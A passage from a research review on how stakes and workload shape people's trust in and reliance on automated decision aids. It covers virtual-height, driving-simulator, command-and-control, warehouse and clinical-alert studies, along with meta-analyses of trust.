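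In a 2023 experiment, participants played an operator who repairs transmitters on another planet. A capsule took them to a fault either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. They extended a ramp from the capsule, crossed it by walking across the laboratory, and reset the transmitter by hand.

Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp unless participants first coated it with the right alloy. To identify the condition, they could open readings of electricity, temperature, radiation and acidity, each of which required a separate test. If they applied the wrong alloy, the ramp began to crack. Those who did not get back to the capsule in time fell for one and a half seconds before the scene faded to white.

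Each participant had one of two aids.

| | Information automation | Decision automation |
|---|---|---|
| What it reported | Whether there was an anomaly, and whether the cause was chemical or energetic | The exact atmospheric condition |
| What it proposed | Nothing | The liquids to mix for the alloy |
| Readings required to finish the task when there was an anomaly | Two | None |
| Readings required to verify the condition when there was an anomaly | Two | Two |

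Neither aid ever made a mistake, though participants did not know this. Hoesterey and Onnasch told them that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety. The analysis included 65 people, 31 with information automation and 34 with decision automation. Each participant completed 16 repairs at each height, in alternating blocks of four.

Participants thought the task was considerably riskier at the greater height, but their trust in the aid did not detectably differ between heights, either on Jian and colleagues' questionnaire or on a single scale from 0% to 100%. Sato and colleagues' threat of a repeated session also had no clear overall effect on trust.

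Height affected checking, which Hoesterey and Onnasch measured as the percentage of the necessary readings that participants opened. People with decision automation checked more at 70 metres than at half a metre, while people with information automation checked about equally at both heights. This interaction accounted for about 6% of the variation in checking that the other effects did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.06).

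The evidence for the interaction is modest. The interaction was barely statistically significant for the number of readings and fell just short of significance for the time participants took before mixing the alloy or extending the ramp (p = .051).

Hoesterey and Onnasch also excluded three people who never opened a reading, despite the instruction to verify. These people checked no more at 70 metres than at half a metre, so if they had decision automation, excluding them made the effect of height look somewhat larger. They probably did have it, because its users could finish the task without opening any readings.

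### Why the information aid left little room for change

These results do not show that danger matters only to people who use decision automation. When the information aid reported a chemical anomaly, three conditions were still possible, and participants had to open two readings to identify the right one, whether or not they trusted the aid. A person who already opened both at half a metre could not open more of the necessary readings at 70 metres.

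When the information aid reported no anomaly, participants could choose to accept the all-clear and walk out, or to open all four readings to make sure. Hoesterey and Onnasch do not report these trials separately, so the trials that required two readings could mask a change in checking.

The decision aid both named the atmospheric condition and proposed the liquids for the alloy. It was the exact diagnosis that made the readings optional, and an aid that gave such a diagnosis without proposing an action would still be information automation. Users of that kind of aid might therefore also check more under danger. An experimenter could test this by adding a third aid that named the condition but left the participant to work out the alloy.

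### More checking with the same trust

Participants checked more when the stakes were higher, but their trust did not change, as the cost model predicts when checking takes the same effort. A wrong diagnosis led to a worse fall at 70 metres than at half a metre, but opening a reading took no more effort.

However, height can also make people cautious in general. Repairs took longer at 70 metres in both groups, by an average of 3.9 seconds with decision automation and 1.7 seconds with information automation. Participants probably spent some of that extra time walking more carefully. The instruction to verify "for their own safety" may also have influenced them more at 70 metres. Adding a 70-metre condition with a ramp that never breaks could separate these explanations from the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. If participants still checked more in that condition, the extra checking would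 come from the height itself.

Hoesterey and Onnasch had predicted that danger would remove the difference in checking between the two aids, but it only reduced it. People with decision automation checked less than people with information automation by 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and by 0.69 at 70 metres. They also checked less as the session went on, mainly at the lower height. Because the aid was always right, checking less did not reduce their accuracy, and they made more correct diagnoses than the other group. The experiment therefore shows how much people depended on the aid under danger, but not whether danger would have helped them avoid following wrong advice.

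Lower trust did not go with more checking across the two groups either. At the start, people with decision automation trusted their aid less than people with information automation did, but they also checked it less over the session. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest that the decision aid seemed to take over a job participants had just learned to do, making them sceptical supervisors, while the information aid seemed like a helpful tool. By the end, both groups had seen their aid work perfectly and trusted it about equally.

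Hösterey, whose doctoral dissertation includes this experiment, used the virtual ramp again to test whether trust explains the effect of an aid's reliability on behaviour. Trust explained the effect only under risk, and only when participants rated their trust with a single question. Chancey and Handley had also found that trust explained behaviour only among people who faced a threat, but they found this with particular parts of a longer questionnaire. Studies with two quite different kinds of stakes therefore support the vulnerability argument.

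That support is partial because the link depended on how the researchers measured trust. Hösterey concludes that trust ratings predict behaviour only when there is some risk, and that even then they are a limited substitute for observing what people do.

### A simulated car in heavy rain

Trust did fall under high risk in a driving simulator. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 drivers in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed on a motorway. Drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet while the automation was on, but remained responsible for safety and could take control at any time. The car's automation was stage 4, which acts instead of advising, so the experiment serves here as a comparison.

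Each drive lasted about 15 minutes. In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove reliably. In the high-risk drive, heavy rain reduced visibility and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. Ebinger and colleagues also told participants that half of their payment depended on how well they drove in the high-risk drive, although everyone received the full amount.

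| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

All three differences are large and in the direction that Ebinger and colleagues predicted. They conclude that drivers adjust both their trust and their behaviour to risk, but the design makes it hard to tell how much of the drivers' response was to danger.

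The high-risk drive always came second. Ebinger and colleagues explain that other research in the same project required this order, and argue that it should have raised trust rather than lowered it, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. This is a reasonable defence of the trust result, but it is weaker for gaze, since people may have lost interest in the videos by the second drive. Still, order alone is unlikely to explain a fall of almost two points on a seven-point scale.

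Researchers can avoid order effects by varying which task participants do first. In a 2026 flight-simulator experiment without automated aids, *Sensory processing sensitivity predicts pilot decision time via indecisiveness*, half of the participants flew the high-risk task first and half flew it second, and the weather was clear in both tasks. However, the danger came from an engine failure, which also increases a pilot's workload.

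### The swerves as evidence about the car

The more serious problem is that the car drove worse in the high-risk drive. Ebinger and colleagues made it swerve slightly so that an accident would seem more likely. But a driver who sees the car drift towards the next lane has good reason to trust its lane-keeping less, even if nothing is at stake. In Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker's terms, the swerves raised both situational risk and relational risk, which is the danger of depending on this particular car.

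The timing of the trust ratings made this worse. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers how much they trusted the system 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each event, and in the high-risk drive these events were the swerves. The average of 3.77 therefore describes trust shortly after the car had made a mistake, not trust during a long stretch of rain in which it drove well. They also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, so drivers could reasonably conclude that the second version was worse than the first.

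A third drive in the same experiment suggests how much swerves alone can reduce trust. It had no rain and no threat to the payment, but the car twice moved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, which Ebinger and colleagues call an automation failure. Trust fell immediately by 31% among drivers who experienced the failure early in the drive and by 35% among those who experienced it late. For comparison, average trust was 34% lower in the high-risk drive than in the low-risk drive.

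These figures are not strictly comparable, because the swerves in the third drive were much stronger and the 34% is a difference between whole-drive averages. But they show that bad driving can lower trust by about a third when nothing else changes.

Rain may have had a similar effect. Drivers might believe that cameras and sensors work less well in heavy rain, and so expect the automation to make more errors. In the cost model, the high-risk drive may have lowered p, drivers' estimate of the car's accuracy, as well as raising L, the loss from an error. Drivers have reason to watch the road in either case, but they have reason to trust the car less only if p falls.

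The threat to the payment gave drivers another reason to watch the road or drive by hand, because the money depended on their driving performance. Johnson's warning about a deadly disease also came with changes to the payment, so participants may have been responding to the warning, the money, or both. Ebinger and colleagues did not measure perceived risk, so it is unclear which of the three changes made the drive feel dangerous.

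A complete test would need eight kinds of drive to cover every combination of rain, swerves and money being present or absent. A smaller test could keep the car's driving identical and change only the consequences of a crash. If drivers watched the road more but their trust stayed the same, the result would agree with the virtual ramp experiment, where the aid was perfect at both heights and only checking changed.

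Other driving research gives some evidence of an effect on behaviour. Ebinger and colleagues describe a desk-based driving game in which people took manual control more often when the scenes were more extreme, with burning cars or corpses on the road. However, some of the obstacles posed ethical decisions, which drivers may want to make themselves even if they think the car drives well.

### How closely simulated danger resembles real danger

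An experimenter can use a cover story to describe any consequence, including one that would be impossible to stage. The experimenter can also change the severity of an outcome without changing the task, although the convoy experiment did not do this. However, a participant can fully understand the story and still have no emotional response to it.

People react to a virtual height even though they know they are in a laboratory. Gromer placed people at five virtual heights between 1 and 20 metres. Their fear and their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, increased with height. Both were also higher in people who were generally more afraid of heights, while heart rate showed no clear effect.

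Hoesterey and Onnasch found no sign that fear added to the workload. As a second task, their participants listened to numbers read aloud and pulled a trigger when they heard their own number. They did this equally well at both heights. But the task was very easy, with 96% to 98% of responses correct, so a small loss of attention might not have shown.

The driving simulator comes closest to a real job, since people do sit in cars that drive themselves. But this realism makes it harder to change the danger without changing anything else. Bad weather makes a real road more dangerous partly because it makes driving harder and automation less dependable, so a realistic simulation of danger also changes the workload and the aid's apparent accuracy. The ramp is a less realistic workplace, but its height can change the danger without changing the task, which is the same at 70 metres as at half a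 metre.

People also get used to danger. On the virtual ramp, perceived risk fell between the first block and the last, mostly at the greater height, although the ramp at 70 metres still seemed clearly riskier than at the lower height. In a different task, participants in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* walked along a virtual plank in midair and felt at greater risk the further out they went. According to *The psychology of escalating risk*, a summary of the same research, they took larger risks over time as their emotional reactions weakened, and the people whose reactions weakened most increased their risks fastest. The main experiment had 160 participants, and another 30 walked a plank at ground level to test whether people were merely getting better at the task.

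If the same thing happens with automated aids, the extra checking at 70 metres should fade with experience, but it did not clearly fade within one session. People with decision automation checked less over time at half a metre but not at 70 metres, even as the height came to seem less risky. However, sixteen repairs are very few compared with the number in a career, and Hoesterey and Onnasch expect the protective effect of danger to weaken with longer exposure. They propose testing the same people over several sessions, because one long session in virtual reality would be too exhausting.

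Habituation also makes it hard to tell whether these experiments understate or overstate the effect of danger at work. Real danger may have a larger effect because a pilot has far more to lose than a volunteer on a virtual ramp. But an experienced pilot may have flown thousands of hours without an accident and feel little fear on an ordinary day, while the volunteer is looking down from 70 metres for the first time.

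Ethics limits how far researchers can close this gap. Hoesterey and Onnasch warned people about the heights when inviting them, excluded one person who met the criterion for a clinical fear of heights, and told everyone they could take off the headset whenever they felt uncomfortable. Another participant stopped after first seeing the drop. These precautions are necessary, but they exclude the people most likely to react strongly from the results. Hoesterey and Onnasch also chose not to make the task more frightening. Their participants rated the 70-metre ramp as distinctly but not extremely risky.

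## Experiments and field studies on workload alone

In a realistic simulation, danger usually brings extra work, as heavy rain does for a driver. Other studies kept the consequences the same and varied or recorded only workload. Busier people followed the aid more in some of these studies and less in others, and their trust often did not change with their behaviour.

The disagreement arises partly because "workload" refers to different things. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, separates load on the task the aid helps with from load on a concurrent task, which the person does at the same time. In the flight simulator, making the circle drift faster adds concurrent load, because the warning light helps only with the gauges. Making the gauges harder to read would add load to the aided task.

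According to Patton, when either task gets harder, people usually depend more on an aid that is always present. The evidence Patton cites includes Dixon and Wickens's 2006 research on drone control and McBride, Rogers and Fisk's 2011 work on workload and age. The effort-saving account predicts this pattern.

### Accepting advice to save clicks

Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, measured trust and dependence separately. Biros, Daly and Gunsch published the experiment as an article in 2004. Forty US Air Force graduate students and officer cadets directed aircraft in a simulated battle while decision automation software recommended where to send the aircraft. Participants could accept one recommendation with a click, or all the current ones from a menu. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

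Half of the participants had to deal with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy forces as the others. Half also read that an enemy had attacked the software and made its recommendations about 15% less reliable. The recommendations did not actually change, because the computers were not powerful enough to alter them during the battle.

| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 6), no attack | 4.72 | 4.90 |
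| Trust (1 to 6), attack | 3.54 | 3.38 |
| Recommendations accepted, no attack | 82% | 84% |
| Recommendations accepted, attack | 42% | 62% |

The story about the attack lowered trust by more than a point, and workload had no clear effect on trust. But among people who had read about the attack, those with the heavy workload accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations. This difference was only just significant, because with ten people in each group it had to exceed 17.5 points.

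Daly concludes that load changes the relationship between trust and use. This requires load to raise acceptance more after the attack story than without it. Load raised acceptance by 20 points after the story and by 2 points without it, but the difference between those effects falls just short of significance (t is about 1.98, calculated from the thesis's figures, and the threshold is 2.03). Load also had less room to raise acceptance among people who already accepted more than four in five recommendations.

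Even so, the pattern makes sense. Suppose an order takes six seconds to give by hand and one second by accepting a recommendation. Someone with four orders to give each minute can give them all by hand in 24 seconds. Ten orders would take the whole minute, so they have to accept some recommendations to keep up, whatever they think of the software.

The recommendations were as good as before, so the experiment doesn't support Daly's warning that busy operators may accept bad advice. Even if the recommendations had become 15% less reliable, most would presumably still have been sound, and accepting 62% of them may have been wiser than accepting 42%.

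Across all 40 participants, trust and use correlated at 0.68, far above the low average in Patton and Wickens's review. One reason is that the attack story lowered both. Another is that people reported on the trust questionnaire how willing they had been to accept the recommendations, which is close to reporting whether they had accepted them.

The 17 Army aviators in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues also seem to have used automation to free their hands. They most often handed over resource management and tracking, which both need continual adjustment. In 68 trials, four per aviator, they handed over resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times without a prompt, compared with 25 times for communications and 24 for system monitoring.

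In a study by Ranes and colleagues, aviators who followed a prompt to switch on the automation rated their workload at 20.8 on average, compared with 15.9 for those who ignored one. The researchers did not control this difference, so the ratings might have been higher partly because the aviators then had automation to supervise. They varied the order of easy and hard periods, which had no clear effect on use of the automation. But every five-minute trial contained both easy and hard periods, so this comparison is little evidence of how the amount of load affects use.

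### A harder task alongside the aided one

In Patton's first experiment, about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. On one side of the screen, a truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill, and students had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other side, they had four seconds to match a four-letter barcode to one of four options. An optional alert showed "DISPATCH" over a full truck. In every 15 trucks, it missed one and gave one false alarm. Although worded as an instruction, the alert indicated only that the truck was full, which students could check at a glance.

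Patton made the barcodes harder by using letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C. Students tried each version with and without the alert, then chose whether to have it for another block.

| | Easy barcodes | Hard barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Barcodes matched correctly | 93% | 81% |
| Trucks dispatched on time | 63% | 57% |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| Trust in the alert (1 to 10) | 5.49 | 5.35 |
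| Confidence in dispatching without it (1 to 10) | 6.55 | 6.33 |

The harder barcodes made students worse at both tasks but had no clear effect on their trust or on whether they chose the alert. In one version 60% of students chose it and in the other 55% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The students' confidence in dispatching trucks hardly fell, so they may not have noticed that the barcodes were making them worse at it. Patton cites a similar result from Horrey and colleagues, in which drivers rated driving with a second task as no harder than driving alone, although they performed significantly worse.

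The timing of the choice may also matter. Students made one choice for a whole block before it began, whereas Daly's participants decided about recommendations during a battle. The extra load also raised workload by only 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than those who did. But Patton asked about trust after the choice, so that the question wouldn't influence what students chose, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

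Patton found only four published articles that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence. In one of them, the load meant to be heavier changed neither performance nor reported workload. The other three had conflicting results. Karpinsky and colleagues found that people under heavy load looked at the aided task less and trusted the aid less. Zhang and Yang also found that people looked at the aided task less, but found no change in trust or reliance. Chien and colleagues found higher trust and compliance under heavy load, but higher reliance under light load.

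Zhang and Yang's result counts against the reduced-monitoring account, because their participants monitored less without losing trust. In Chien and colleagues' experiment, compliance and reliance moved in opposite directions, which a single acceptance rate could have hidden.

Interruptions also add workload. In the 2024 experiment by Sato and colleagues, they affected response time but not trust, perhaps because an interruption delays people without stopping them from seeing how well the aid performs. Response time is an ambiguous measure of dependence, since a slow response can mean that someone was checking the aid or was busy with something else.

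### When the aided problem gets harder

Patton's other two experiments increased the workload of the aided task itself. Participants moved their own ship around a screen and tried to identify which other ship was hunting or shadowing them. An optional aid, a form of information automation, outlined suspicious ships in yellow or red.

In the first of these experiments, 50 people saw between 5 and 20 other ships. They switched the aid on in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20. This difference was significant (p = .03), but Patton tested it after finding no clear effect across all four numbers of ships (p = .13). The second experiment used a wider range of difficulty, and its analysis included 86 people.

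| Other ships | Correct answers | Aid switched on | Trust in the aid | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 45% | 3.20 | 3.31 |
| 15 | 56% | 78% | 3.2–3.3 | 2.3–2.4 |
| 28 | 49% | 83% | 3.49 | 2.17 |

Use of the aid nearly doubled as the number of ships rose from 2 to 28, while average trust rose by only 0.29 and confidence in doing the task alone fell by 1.14. People seem to have switched the aid on mainly because they doubted themselves, which fits Riley's earlier suggestion about self-confidence.

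Patton also tried to separate how hard the task was from how hard it felt, by showing people either 2 or 28 ships before they saw 15. This didn't work, because both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult. In a statistical model that included all the measures, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use of the aid, but reported workload and trust did not.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found instead that people followed the aid less on harder problems. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a ship to avoid collisions, and an aid recommended turning left or right in 32 of the encounters. Encounters were harder when the two turns were more similar in safety.

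| Problem | Encounters | Wrong recommendations | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0 | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 3 | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 5 | 64% |

Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to follow the aid more on harder problems, even though it made more errors on them. Wickens and Dixon had compared this kind of dependence to clinging to a concrete life preserver.

The students noticed some of the aid's errors, following 75% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones. Part of the drop in how often they followed the aid on hard problems therefore came from rejecting bad advice. But they also followed fewer of the correct recommendations on hard problems than on medium ones. Half of the students saw the aid's stated confidence, which was lower on harder problems, but seeing it made no clear difference to how often they followed the aid.

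Pharmer and colleagues attribute the lower compliance to a loss of trust after the aid's errors. However, they measured trust only once, at the end, so they have no ratings showing that students trusted the aid less on hard problems than on easy ones. The students may have had one overall opinion of the aid and rejected its advice whenever the other turn looked better.

The aid got worse as the problem got harder in both tasks, but it remained far better than guessing only in Patton's. On Pharmer and colleagues' hard problems, the aid was right in 7 of 12 encounters (58%), while someone choosing left or right at random would be right about half the time. People therefore lost little by ignoring the aid. In Patton's task with 20 ships, the aid had highlighted the hostile ship by the end of 62% of trials, although sometimes along with others. Someone picking a ship at random would find it 5%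 of the time.

The two studies also gave different feedback. After each encounter, students in Pharmer and colleagues' study saw a score that reflected how safely they had passed the other ship. Patton's participants learned whether their answer was correct but not which ship had been hostile, so they often could not tell whether the aid had been wrong. Switching on the highlights was also less of a commitment than following a recommendation, because people could look at the highlights and still choose another ship.

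### Why extra load can change behaviour in either direction

The cost model helps explain these differences. In the earlier example, where an error costs 10, a harder concurrent task raises the cost of checking above its benefit. When the problem the aid helps with is harder, the aid can also become less accurate, which makes checking worthwhile again.

| | Aid's accuracy | Cost of checking | Expected loss from accepting | Better choice |
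|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 90% | 0.5 | 1 | Check |
| Harder concurrent task | 90% | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| Harder aided problem | 70% | 2 | 3 | Check |

Extra load can therefore be a reason to accept an aid's advice more often or to check it more often. People can only check it if the task allows them to. In the warehouse, checking took only a glance, so the alert saved little effort even when the barcodes were hard. With 28 ships moving at once, nobody could follow them all, so participants had little choice but to use the aid or guess.

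The effect of extra work also depends on which ability it uses. People whose hands are busy have a reason to accept advice that saves movements, even if they have time to think about it. If the work occupies their eyes instead, they see less of the aid's performance, which may or may not change their trust.

Busy people can also forget that checking is an option. Daly describes an earlier command-and-control experiment by Fields in which participants could contact another source to verify suspicious information. Some said afterwards that they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten that they could. An experimenter who looked only at how often they checked might conclude that they trusted the information.

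A general workload rating combines all these demands, which makes results like those of Pearson and colleagues hard to interpret. In their study, all the students had the same task, but those who reported more workload trusted an automated map less.

### Automation that adds to the load

Using automation can also create workload. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, aviators scored about one point higher for each 10% increase in their use of the automation, but they didn't report a lower workload. They may have felt just as busy because they still had to supervise the tasks they had handed over.

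Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, found something similar for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and carried out emergency procedures in a simulated control room. One version of the automation acted only with the operator's consent, and a more automated version acted unless the operator intervened, so both did more than give information.

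The more automated version sped up responses in some tasks but did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it made people feel busier and more pressed for time, particularly during simpler tasks. Trust in the two versions did not differ significantly overall, but the general attitudes to automation that participants reported beforehand predicted how they used and rated it. Watkins and colleagues also found that physiological measures, such as brain and heart activity, showed effects of automation and task type that did not always appear in the questionnaires.

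Warning systems in hospitals can themselves add work. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false or unhelpful alarms interrupted staff, who sometimes ignored them or switched them off. A link between high workload and low compliance in hospitals may therefore arise because poor alerts cause both.

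### Clinicians' responses to alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of electronic health records from a network of clinics in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) received about 1.27 million reminders, which proposed care such as a vaccination or a diabetes test, and 326,000 drug alerts, which warned of allergies and drug interactions.

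The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Workload could hardly reduce that rate further, so the evidence about workload comes mainly from the reminders.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | No clear difference |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
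| Repeats make up five percentage points more of the reminders | 10% lower |

The percentages in the right-hand column are relative. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar clinician with four would accept about 14%.

The number of visits is a poor measure of how busy someone is when a reminder appears. A full-time clinician sees more patients in a year than a part-time one, but may have just as long for each. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking, so their finding that the amount of work made no difference doesn't show that clinicians respond to alerts equally well when rushed.

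Repetition seems to have mattered more. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Clinicians overrode 88% of these repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

The clinicians may still have been paying attention, since a doctor who knows that a patient has refused a vaccine has no reason to accept the reminder at the next visit. Ancker and colleagues also checked whether clinicians gradually became less responsive to six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. The researchers think it fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

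Timing may explain some of the overrides, since most of the reminders appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff typically said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment because they had opened the record for another purpose. One participant felt no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were too poor to rely on. Clinicians may therefore ignore an alert because they distrust it, because it arrives at the wrong time, or because they already know what it says, and the override record looks the same in each case.

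### Real consequences in clinical records

Clinical records show what professionals do when a wrong decision could injure a patient, which no laboratory can reproduce. They also cover years of ordinary work, long enough for habits to form. These clinicians overrode more than 99% of the drug alerts, so the possibility of serious harm does not by itself make people act on warnings. Many of those overrides may have been correct, because clinicians often know things about a patient that the software does not, but Ancker and colleagues did not review individual cases to check whether they were.

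The records can't isolate the effect of the consequences, because no comparable group of clinicians worked without them. The consequences vary from patient to patient, but other factors vary with them. A patient with several serious illnesses has more to lose from a bad drug combination, takes more drugs, triggers more alerts and needs more of the clinician's attention. The clinician is also more likely to have a good reason to prescribe a risky combination.

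Clinicians whose patients had more illnesses accepted fewer reminders, though the evidence was weaker after Ancker and colleagues adjusted for other differences (p = .06). Higher stakes, harder work or less suitable reminders could explain this. Recording each alert's severity would help tell these explanations apart, but severe alerts may also be more accurate, which would give clinicians a reason to accept them whatever the stakes.

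The records also don't show what clinicians themselves stood to lose. Even after adjusting for how ill the patients were, Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert. They suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology. Greater fear of blame or greater trust in the software could also explain the difference, and the records contain no trust ratings.

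A clinic network could learn more by stopping repeated low-risk reminders for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, then comparing how the two halves respond to the remaining alerts at each level of severity. The groups would receive different numbers of alerts, but their patients would be equally ill on average. With a short trust questionnaire, the network could also see whether clinicians who accepted more alerts had come to trust them more or just had fewer to deal with.

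## What meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to larger studies. The average can be more precise than any single result, but it retains the studies' flaws, such as pairing a threat with a worse aid or using a questionnaire that measured something other than trust. It also can't cover conditions that no study has tested.

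A flaw in one experiment can carry over into a pooled average. Sato and colleagues' threat of a repeated session, Johnson's larger bonus and the virtual ramp all raised the stakes without clearly changing average trust. In Ebinger and colleagues' driving simulator, trust fell by 1.78 standard deviations, but the car also swerved. As a rough calculation, counting the first three results as zero gives a simple average fall of about 0.45 standard deviations. That would look like a moderate effect of stakes on trust, although all of it would come from the simulator experiment.

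### Few studies of stakes and workload to average

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) combined 164 comparisons from 30 studies. The average difference in trust was 0.48 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10. Sixteen studies also provided 63 correlations between trust and another factor.

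| Factors | Average difference in trust, in standard deviations | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The environment | Too few studies | Too few studies |

The average effect of 0.48 for trust in automation mostly reflects differences between people and between automated systems. Risk and workload are environmental factors, so the average provides almost no evidence about their effects. It gives an experimenter who plans to threaten volunteers with a longer session little reason to expect an effect of about half a standard deviation.

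More studies of workload would not necessarily have produced a useful average either. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, a heavier workload raised trust in the group that faced a threat and lowered it by a similar amount in the other group. If many laboratories repeated the experiment and got the same result, a meta-analysis that ignored the threat would produce a precise estimate that workload has, on average, almost no effect on trust. To find the interaction between workload and threat, the analyst would have to record whether each group faced a threat.

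Later meta-analyses have only partly filled the gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011) divided the influences on trust in robots into human, robot and environmental factors. Its 2021 successor, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, replaced "environmental" with "contextual" and found significant influences of all three kinds. Researchers have therefore found that some features of the situation affect trust in robots, but context is a broad category, and an effect of one feature is not evidence about another, such as a penalty for errors.

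Kaplan and colleagues carried out a similar meta-analysis of trust in AI in 2021. In *Trust in AI*, a presentation to a National Academies workshop, co-author Hancock (2021) called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" and listed contextual effects among the areas most in need of study.

Kaplan and colleagues included only articles that analysed trust as an outcome. This criterion is sensible for a meta-analysis of trust, but it excludes much of the evidence on stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues' large experiments with money at stake, for example, would not qualify. Combining the evidence on stakes would require collecting studies of behaviour separately.

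*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) did combine studies of behaviour, but to answer a different question. After screening 20,485 records, Schuler found 22 studies in which people used an imperfect diagnostic aid while doing a second task, and could follow, ignore or check the aid.

When an aid's alarms were correct 10 percentage points more often, people followed them without checking about 7 points more often (a slope of 0.74). People also more often relied on the aid's silence without checking when that silence was more often justified (a slope of 0.89). They checked less as the aid improved, but only a few articles reported checking.

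All of these participants had a second task, so the studies could in principle have provided evidence about workload. But Schuler treated everything else the studies varied as noise, so the analysis gives no estimate of the effect of workload or stakes. Patton found four articles on workload, but they reported too few usable figures to average.

### A meta-analysis of vulnerability

*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to provide the missing estimate. It covers 36 effects from 21 studies of trust in robots and virtual agents, and classifies each study by what made its participants vulnerable. The average effect on trust was 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.33 without four extreme results.

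| Source of vulnerability | Average effect on trust | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Depending on a robot that may be incompetent | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Financial risk in an economic game | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Most of the effects behind these figures compare two versions of a robot, or two kinds of experience with one. The figures do not compare more vulnerable people with less vulnerable people. In one study, participants exercised with either a robot or a tablet as their instructor. In another, they played an economic game with a partner that had either a good or a bad reputation. The figure of 0.26 for financial risk is therefore the average effect of such differences when money was involved, and does not mean that putting money at stake raised trust by 0.26 standard deviations.

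Two of the studies varied something closer to stakes or workload. Liang and Lee changed the level of risk in a card game, and Stanton and Stevens changed the difficulty of a task. But McKenna and colleagues took effects from the first study that compare kinds of information, and effects from the second that compare ways a robot directed its gaze. They left out task difficulty because it was not part of the robot's behaviour. This makes sense in a review meant to help people design robots, but it excluded the comparisons that would have been most useful for this report.

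The categories could still show whether a robot's design matters more in some risky situations than in others. McKenna and colleagues recommend focusing on robots' performance because only that category's average was clearly above zero. However, the four categories did not differ reliably from one another (p = .53). The gap between 0.49 for performance and 0.26 for financial risk is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.19.

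The 21 studies also did not all measure trust as an attitude. Three measured it only through behaviour, and nine combined behaviour with a questionnaire.

### Trust and dependence across people

Even a good estimate of how stakes affect trust would not show how stakes affect behaviour, which depends partly on how closely trust and behaviour are related. Patton and Wickens found that the correlation between the two across people was quite low. In a dissertation the previous year, Patton reviewed 14 articles on the same question and found an average correlation of 0.15.

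Squaring this correlation gives 0.02, so differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 55% of people with above-average trust will also show above-average dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The 25 correlations behind this average ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with only six people, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. The same article reported a correlation of −0.16, also from six people.

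The 25 correlations are not all independent. Five come from one article by Chien and colleagues: two are based on 360 people and three on groups of 120. The three groups probably together make up the same 360 people, so the average may count them more than once. Another article reported the value of a significant correlation but not that of a non-significant one, and Patton notes that this may have distorted the average slightly.

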